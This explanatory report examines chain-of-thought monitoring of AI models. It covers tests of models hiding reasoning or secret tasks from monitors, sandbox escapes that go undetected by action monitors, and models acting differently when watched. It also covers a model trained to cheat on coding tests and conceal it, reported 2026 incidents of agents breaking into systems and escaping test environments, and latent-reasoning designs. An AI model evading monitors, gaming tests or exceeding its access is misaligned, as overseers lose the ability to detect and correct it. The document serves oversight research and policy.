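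Another of OpenAI's tests had a much better result. Astra had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing a programming task. The problems required between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, so Astra had to write out its working. It solved them, but a monitor that read everything Astra wrote detected this every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. However, the monitor had been told to look for an irrelevant mathematics task, and monitors usually have less information than that.

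AISI's December findings, described in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), are similarly mixed. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified material out of their reasoning, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models explicitly told to omit something, and it has no figures on how often models omit material in ordinary use.

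### How much can a model do without writing?

Control over the trace matters less if a model doesn't need the trace. AISI measures how well a model does without one using a time horizon. Researchers make the model answer competition mathematics problems immediately, then find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. They express that difficulty as the time a strong student would need, so a 30-minute horizon means the model immediately solves half of the problems that would take such a student 30 minutes.

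In September, AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, up nearly ninefold from 3.6 minutes for Sol, but cautioned that Astra might have met some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimated a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely, while stressing that its methods were rough. Even the bottom of that range is more than double Sol's horizon, so contamination would have to be severe to explain the whole increase. In December, AISI's figure was about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for the models it had tested before.

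This bears on the best argument for trusting traces, which is that a model must write down whatever it can't work out without writing. METR found almost no hidden clue use where the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue. That finding can remain true even as fewer clues require written reasoning. Refund decisions never had this protection, since a person can make one in seconds. The longer horizon puts in doubt the protection for somewhat larger plans, such as working out which of several safeguards a code change would disable. Contest problems are an imperfect guide to these plans because they give the solver everything needed, whereas an agent usually has to look things up, which leaves actions to monitor.

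If traces become less useful, monitors will have to rely more on those actions. AISI's December results are discouraging here too. The institute told models to try to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

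The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In its own sandbox test, OpenAI found that Astra could evade a monitor that read only the trace, particularly when Astra reasoned briefly, but never evaded one that read both the trace and the actions.

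### Why is this happening?

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability rather than to changes in design or direct pressure on its traces. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 10 November 2026) examines the causes more systematically. It tracks how pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning and text written by other models affect the same two properties: a model's control over its trace and its ability to perform tasks without one.

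The pretraining result is the most troubling. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and perplexity measures how well it has learned to do so. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that in fact came next at position $i$ of a text with $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can also do more without written reasoning. Since lowering perplexity is roughly the purpose of pretraining, a developer can't avoid this effect without giving up much of what makes a new model better.

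draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish how the two measures relate in their own models, as OpenAI has done. The evidence is a strong correlation. Developers usually lower perplexity by adding computing power, better data and more parameters all at once, so it's hard to say which of these does the work. For someone who only wants to know where the trend is heading, that hardly matters.

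In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace, as can training on text written by models. The reinforcement learning finding seems to contradict the March study, in which OLMo lost control over its trace as training went on. The difference is likely due to the kind of training. OLMo was a small model trained on mathematics, which did not reward following odd instructions, while a leading developer trains its models on a wide range of tasks, many of which reward doing exactly as the prompt asks. Whatever the reason, the trend measured on one small model did not predict the next large one well.

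OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies. A model that can omit things from its trace might never do so. OpenAI still concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had written much the same two months earlier in *An Alien Mind* (2026): "Our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." AISI agrees about the direction, and in December Taylor and colleagues added that some of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

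### Designs that reason without text

An ordinary language model carries only text from one step to the next, but network designers can build models that carry more than text.

One way is to run each token through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. A 60-layer network that runs its layers three times gives each token as many sequential steps of computation as a 180-layer network, with no additional text for a monitor to read. Draganover cites news reports that Astra uses such a design. OpenAI believes that Astra's limited use of it has done little harm to monitorability so far, but the November study found that some design changes do increase what a model can do without writing.

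A more radical change would let the model pass itself notes that aren't text. In the notation used for the whiteboard, the model would take in both the text $S_k$ and a list of numbers $h_k$ from the previous step, and hand on new versions of both:

$$(S_{k+1},\ h_{k+1}) = F(S_k,\ h_k)$$

A future model might still write reasoning text $S$ that reads well but do its actual reasoning in its hidden states $h$. This is often called latent reasoning. A checkpoint designed to read $S$ would run as before and report nothing unusual.

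*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in May, reports that experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. It draws on interviews with 25 people from AI companies, governments, charities and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. None is certain. The report bases its argument on how many there are and on the observation that oversight currently depends on features of AI systems that nobody chose for that purpose.

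Agents now mostly store their notes and send each other messages in text, which a monitor can read. Future agents might store memories as numbers, or keep adjusting their own weights between sessions, so that the system in use is slightly different from the one that was tested. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found in December that models sometimes also change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them. That makes it harder to know whether the traces from a test resemble those a model writes in actual use.

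*Loss of Oversight* treats one alternative, monitoring actions alone, as a minimum of protection. It judges another, examining a model's internal activations, too immature to make up for losses elsewhere, though these methods are promising and some companies already use the simple ones.

### Keeping verdicts out of training

The easiest countermeasure is to keep judgments of the trace out of training. A large developer can make sure that no reward depends on the trace and have software check every training run for mistakes, as OpenAI's now does. The shop can keep the checkpoint's verdicts out of the material it uses to train its assistant. It can still fix the problems that the checkpoint finds. If the flags reveal that a goodwill code skips the approval step, for example, the shop can remove the code from the payments system. The assistant can then no longer use the code, and it hasn't been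 rewarded for leaving the code out of its trace.

This policy protects against only one of the causes. Astra became harder to monitor even though OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the traces. A developer that follows the policy also has to accept a model whose traces contain plans for misconduct, and can't simply train those sentences away. Competitors who don't follow it may get a model that looks better behaved.

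### Tracking each release

Korbak and colleagues urged developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, which requires measuring it. In March 2026, OpenAI promised to report controllability and monitorability for each new leading model, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The public knows about Astra's decline largely because OpenAI kept this promise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends standard tests with published results in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

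Developers report unevenly on how well their models' reasoning traces can be monitored. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for them to disclose: whether the trace reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how much a monitor detects, and how much the trace adds to that detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. The paper also proposes that developers give outsiders access to traces, without which outsiders cannot check the reported numbers.

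The measurements may themselves become less reliable. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the monitor's detection rate was lower when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable than when it asked Astra to be more monitorable. The rate for Sol hardly changed. Oddly, asking Astra to be easier to monitor didn't raise the rate above its usual level. A model that can change its detection rate on request might in principle also do so without a request, which could make a company overconfident about its monitors.

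Tracking is also useful only if developers act on bad results. OpenAI released Astra despite its lower score because it judged that Astra was better behaved overall and that monitors reading both traces and actions still worked well. That decision is defensible for one model, but OpenAI expects that similar declines in future generations would soon make it much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct.

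### Training for informative traces

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train models to be monitorable. Rewarding a model for traces that a monitor rates highly would bring back the problem that Baker and colleagues found, so their method uses no monitor and instead rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the answer that follows.

For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each with an answer $o_i$. The reward compares how probable the answer is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces for that prompt:

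$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns and $|o_i|$ is the length of the answer in tokens.

A model might write four traces for one refund request, each followed by a single-token answer, "refund" or "refuse". Two traces argue for a refund and two argue against it. The model gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 after each trace that argues for it and 0.1 after each trace that argues against it, so the average is 0.5. A trace that argues for the refund and leads to it then gets a reward of ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If all four traces contained only "Decide now", the probability would be 0.5 after each, and the reward would be zero.

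Training caps the reward, so traces that are already informative all score the same and the training effort goes into improving the others. It also penalizes the model if the answers that follow a given trace drift away from those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model could raise its score by giving ordinary words meanings that only it can decode, which would make its traces useless to other readers.

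Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair damage from rewards for brevity. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, then applied their method. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated from 0 to 4 how completely and how clearly each trace gave the reasoning behind the answer.

| Test problems | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
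|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The monitor's losses were small, so the repairs are small too. They are still useful because a developer could keep most of the savings and recover up to about half of what the monitor had lost. The gain was largest on the science test, which came from the same collection as the training problems, and less than half as large on mathematics.

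The second experiment matters more for checkpoints. It began with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor that read its trace.

| Model | Cheats that the monitor flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to hide | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training for informative traces, without the penalty for drift | 54.5% | 20.1% |
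| After the full method | 37.4% | 3.9% |

A model rewarded simply for writing more reached only 3.9% detection with traces of about the same length, so the improvement came from what the traces contained. The full method also produced the most programs that really worked. It can succeed by leading a model to reveal its cheating or to switch to an approach that involves less cheating.

Anwar and colleagues also report gains on models with undamaged traces. Monitors predicted unsafe behaviour better on three benchmarks, and the traces influenced the final answers more. In the brevity experiment, training didn't noticeably increase the model's control over its trace, though that had been an obvious worry.

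This is the most encouraging work so far, but the result is early. In the cheating experiment, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheats. The models were also far less capable than Astra. The method restores traces that were deliberately damaged, and it may help less when traces shrink because the model no longer needs them. Anwar and colleagues also concede that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its traces. Leaving the monitor out of training only avoids showing the model which monitor it has to evade.

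Other methods do use a judge. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three ways of training for monitorability, one of which uses reinforcement learning with judgments from a second language model. These judgments give the model more specific guidance about what a good trace looks like, but the model may also learn to write traces that suit that particular judge. A developer using this method would therefore need to test the result with monitors that played no part in the training.

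The reward for informative traces also doesn't favor traces that include the customer's threat to post a bad review. It measures how much the trace helps predict the answer beyond what the prompt provides, and the threat is already in the prompt. A trace that reads "approve, because the headphones arrived broken" predicts the approval just as well as one that includes the threat, so it would earn the same reward.

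## Does checking the reasoning make it transparent, and to whom?

A reasoning trace helps only the people and programs that can read it. The largest providers show customers a shortened version of a model's reasoning or none at all. A provider's monitor may therefore read a full trace that the shop, its customer and an outside evaluator never see.

Seeing a trace is also different from being able to use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open models analyse computer code for security holes. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, which is about as much information as any monitor could have.

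For the smallest of the three models, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across all three models, the jury caught only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. One of the analyses it missed was a warning that null characters inside text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the danger didn't exist. The jury accepted the analysis unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it.

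This monitor did badly even though nothing was hidden from it. A stronger jury might do better, and the humans agreed only moderately among themselves. In a companion experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

### Who can see what

The provider runs the model, so it can read the raw trace and decide what to pass on. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw trace. A customer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, or receive an empty field, which is the default on Anthropic's newer models. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back on the next turn so that the model can continue from it. Customers can't easily get around this by asking the model to put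 its reasoning in the answer, because several of the newer models may refuse.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. Customers have to opt in to summaries and may have to verify their organisation first. They can also request the encrypted reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that Google also shows summaries.

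Other providers return the reasoning text itself. The interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 do so, according to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026). A company that runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on its own machines also gets the raw reasoning text, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on. OpenAI's hosted models don't provide the raw text.

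| Audience | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's hosted models | Models that come with the raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Raw trace | Raw trace if it hosts the model, nothing if the business does |
| Business that deploys the model | A summary or an empty field, and an encrypted copy | Raw trace |
| User of the business's product | What the business passes on, at most a summary | What the business passes on, up to the raw trace |
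| Outside evaluator or regulator | The same as the business, unless the provider grants more | Raw trace |

Outside evaluators depend heavily on what the provider chooses to share. Even AISI, a government institute, had to leave two OpenAI models out of part of its cheating analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Researchers without special access may get almost nothing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI models on European Court of Human Rights cases, using three prompt wordings. The reasoning summary came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three wordings, although the models used between 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens on average and OpenAI billed for them. The researchers judged only the answers because they had no reliable record of the reasoning.

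### When the checkpoint reads a paraphrase

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, and the shop moves it to Opus 5.5 without changing the display setting. The shop's checkpoint will then receive empty fields instead of summaries. If the software counts missing reasoning as a "clear" verdict, the dashboard will not show the problem.

Software can avoid this mistake because it can tell hidden reasoning from absent reasoning. Anthropic sends a reasoning block with an encrypted copy of the reasoning even when it leaves out the text, and sends no block when the model skipped reasoning. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. If a response used 3,000 reasoning tokens but includes no readable reasoning, the checkpoint should record the reasoning as unread.

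A summary is harder to deal with because it looks like evidence. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered some of the hidden traces and found them more detailed than the providers' summaries. Li and colleagues point out that a summariser can drop hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

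In the shop, a summary might describe the assistant's plan to use the goodwill code only as "working out how to process the refund", and the monitor would pass it. Or the assistant might consider the code and reject it, and the summary might mention the code but omit the rejection, which would cause a false alarm. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. That should help more with a plan that takes up half the trace than with a remark the model makes once.

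If a monitor catches 90% of bad plans from raw traces, but the summaries keep the passage that reveals the plan in only 60% of those cases, detection falls to 54%. The shop can't measure the 60% separately without the raw traces. But it can plant bad cases in a test copy of the assistant and count how many its monitor flags from the summaries. This measures the combined effect of the summariser's omissions and the monitor's errors.

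How much a text reveals also depends on what else the reader can see. For example, "Approve, because the headphones arrived broken" looks fine by itself, but a reader who can also see the customer's message would find that it mentions a bad review and no damage.

The reader's ability matters too. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, eight monitors read the same solutions, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525, close to guessing, to 0.844. Several of the stronger monitors did better without the right answer than weaker ones did with it. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from using a better monitor than from giving the monitor more information. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes judging traces by how well weaker models can follow them, which suits the common case of a cheap monitor checking an expensive model.

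### What visible reasoning does to people

People find raw reasoning traces harder to follow and more frustrating than summaries of them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated reasoning on a five-point scale, with 25 people for each of four kinds of text. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored about 3.5 for being easy to follow, and summaries of the same traces scored about 4.5. For frustration, the raw traces scored 4.58 and the summaries 2.04.

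Participants in this study rated summaries as more complete than the raw traces. When asked how far they agreed that the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps, they gave the summaries 4.54 and the raw traces 3.33, although a summary of under 100 words leaves out most of the steps by design. Readers apparently judged completeness by how smoothly the text read, and they had no way to know what the summariser had cut.

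Ratings don't measure whether people make better decisions. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining Too Much?*. They had 559 people each solve ten problems in the style of the American law-school entrance exam with a model's help. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw a summary of its reasoning beside the answer, and some read the full reasoning trace before the answer. Summaries raised trust but didn't change performance, while full traces made performance worse. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

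Palod and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 125 people to accept or reject answers they mostly couldn't check. Each participant saw eight hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half the answers were wrong. The table's acceptance rates for wrong answers are calculated from the precision and recall given in the paper.

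| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing people a raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones by only two. These results are more favorable to raw traces than their conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. But with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the two-point rise could easily be chance, and so could the drop to 47% with arguments on both sides. The safer interpretation is that raw traces did little to help people reject wrong answers.

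The study by Fernandes and colleagues deserves more weight because it was much larger and they registered the design in advance. But they showed the full trace before the answer and the summary beside the answer, so the timing may explain part of the difference. Neither study provides evidence that ordinary users will catch a model's mistakes by reading its reasoning.

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces and summaries helped most when participants already knew something about the problem. The people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who were looking for errors in traces, complained that the text was too long, repeated itself and doubled back. They checked doubtful steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they knew. An employee of the shop who knows the refund policy can check a trace about headphones against that knowledge, but the customer mostly can't.

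*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a confident or hedged tone strongly affected trust. If a summariser removes the model's "I'm not sure about the date", a lay reader loses one of the few cues they could have used.

### Should providers show the raw trace?

Users who want raw traces often have a practical reason. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the saved logs of a coding session to see why the agent had acted as it did, and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. A developer in that position knows the code and could have used the trace, whatever the experiments imply about lay readers. The developer Armin Ronacher has also complained about hidden traces, but in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) he grants that raw traces can be long and confusing, and that this is probably a good reason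 to keep them separate from what users normally see.

Outsiders have a stronger case for seeing the raw traces. When a provider reports that its monitor catches a given share of misconduct, the figure is based on traces that nobody else can read, and an evaluator who has only summaries can't rerun the test. Nor can that evaluator check a claim that the model's traces remain informative, which the latest results have put in doubt.

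Providers give several reasons for withholding the text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says only "For safety". Anthropic refers to preventing misuse. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure because it would pressure developers to "sanitize" or "curate" the reasoning. A developer embarrassed by its model's reasoning would be tempted to train the model to make it more presentable, and a monitor would then see only the altered reasoning.

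What training against a monitor did to OpenAI's coding model shows that the temptation is real, but the argument applies to publishing traces. An evaluator who reads them under a confidentiality agreement is a much smaller audience than the public, and a developer can show traces and still keep them out of the reward. Showing a summary is one way to relieve the pressure, since the provider can tidy the summary and leave the trace alone. But users then get the kind of curated version that the Forum doesn't want monitors to receive.

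Traces can contain material that should stay private. Panfilov and colleagues found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials in encrypted reasoning that developers had posted publicly along with their session logs. Some of the personal information didn't appear in anything the user had typed. These findings support the providers' caution about displaying traces. They also weaken the case for giving customers text they can't read, because the developers couldn't check the encrypted reasoning for secrets before posting it.

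Competition also gives providers a reason to withhold raw traces, because a rival can train its own model on them. Bhambri and colleagues have some evidence that raw traces work better for this than summaries. They trained four small models on four kinds of reasoning text, and raw traces from DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, even though people had rated them the least readable. Critics can reply that several strong models already come with their traces, so a rival has other sources. A provider whose model is well ahead of those will understandably find this unconvincing.

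Most of these objections apply to wide release and still allow narrower access. Evaluators could read raw traces on the provider's premises. A business could supply its own rules, and the provider could run a monitor that applies them to the raw trace and returns only the verdict. The monitor would then check the assistant's actual words against the shop's $50 limit, and the trace would stay on the provider's servers. The shop would have to trust the provider to run the monitor properly, but it already has to trust the provider's summary.

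### What a stopped user learns

When a checkpoint stops someone's request, that person may care more about why it was stopped than about the model's reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring of its API is a useful example because OpenAI documents it fairly candidly. Suppose the monitor stops the refund assistant mid-conversation. The error goes to the shop's software, and the customer sees whatever the shop has programmed it to display, perhaps only that something went wrong.

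OpenAI advises developers to show the available information to the user or to the operator responsible for the task. There may be little to show, because the reason attached to an alert can be empty, including for customers who have an agreement that OpenAI will retain none of their data. OpenAI also cautions that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. A shop that tells a customer "your request violated our policies" would therefore claim more than OpenAI does.

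Reviewing those actions requires records. Each alert includes identifiers for the request and the response, so the shop can find the exchange in its own files if it kept them. OpenAI doesn't offer the alerts as a complete audit history, and a failed look-up can mean a record is missing, incomplete or inaccessible to that customer.

Even if a shop keeps perfect files, it has some of the reasoning behind the monitor's verdict only as a summary or as encrypted text. Staff can compare what the assistant did with what it was supposed to do, but they can't read the passage that triggered the flag. If the flag was a mistake, they may be able to show that the assistant's actions were harmless, but they still won't know what the monitor misread.

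To help with later disputes, a provider could give customers a hash of the trace, like the one in Mnemom's checkpoint records, with each alert and keep the trace for a while. An auditor could then read the trace and confirm that it was the one the monitor had judged. This would not help customers whose agreements forbid retention.

OpenAI's developer documentation describes no appeal for a stopped API conversation. In practice, the customer appeals to the shop, where a staff member can look at the order and issue the refund by hand. The shop can make that easy by telling the customer that an automated check has held the request, that this isn't an accusation, and when a person will decide. None of this requires revealing the trace or the monitor's rules.

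### Proposals for accountability

The incidents of 2026 made access to models' reasoning a legal question as well as an engineering one. In *Suspicious Minds*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. They begin with that summer's events, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a third party's test environment and hacked several companies.

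Investigators can tell from an agent's actions alone that a break-in happened, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent misunderstood its limits or knew them and went ahead. AISI's tests of Astra showed that a reasoning trace can sometimes settle this. Investigators therefore need to know how often such traces leave things out, because they may otherwise clear an agent that knew its limits but whose trace looks innocent.

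The Frontier Model Forum recommends published tests of monitorability. OpenAI already has such a suite, with 13 tests in 24 environments, according to its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. The Forum also asks developers to let monitorability scores influence their choice of training data and methods, and to prefer network designs that require a model to write out long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals.

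These norms are voluntary and leave developers considerable discretion. Developers would report results "as appropriate", and the Forum accepts that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Under its brief, the public would see scores, but the companies that compute them would keep the underlying traces. A regulator would need those traces to check a score, and the Forum's argument against public disclosure is not a reason to withhold them from a regulator.

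Some useful disclosures don't involve traces. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that companies should reveal how far their network designs allow a model to reason or communicate without text. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined the underlying measure, a proxy for how much step-by-step work a model can do before it has to write something down. For instance, running the same layers three times would raise it. A company could report this figure without showing competitors any reasoning, and outsiders could track it from one model to the next. The figure would indicate how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but the company would still have to test how much it actually does.

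Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should state which property it concerns, which form of the reasoning the evidence comes from, and which links in the argument have been tested and which are assumed. Under this standard, a seller who advertised that a checkpoint "reads the model's reasoning" would have to specify that the checkpoint reads a provider's summary, that the seller tested detection on summaries from one model, and that the seller assumes the summaries keep the passages that matter. The shop could then ask for a test on the model it uses.
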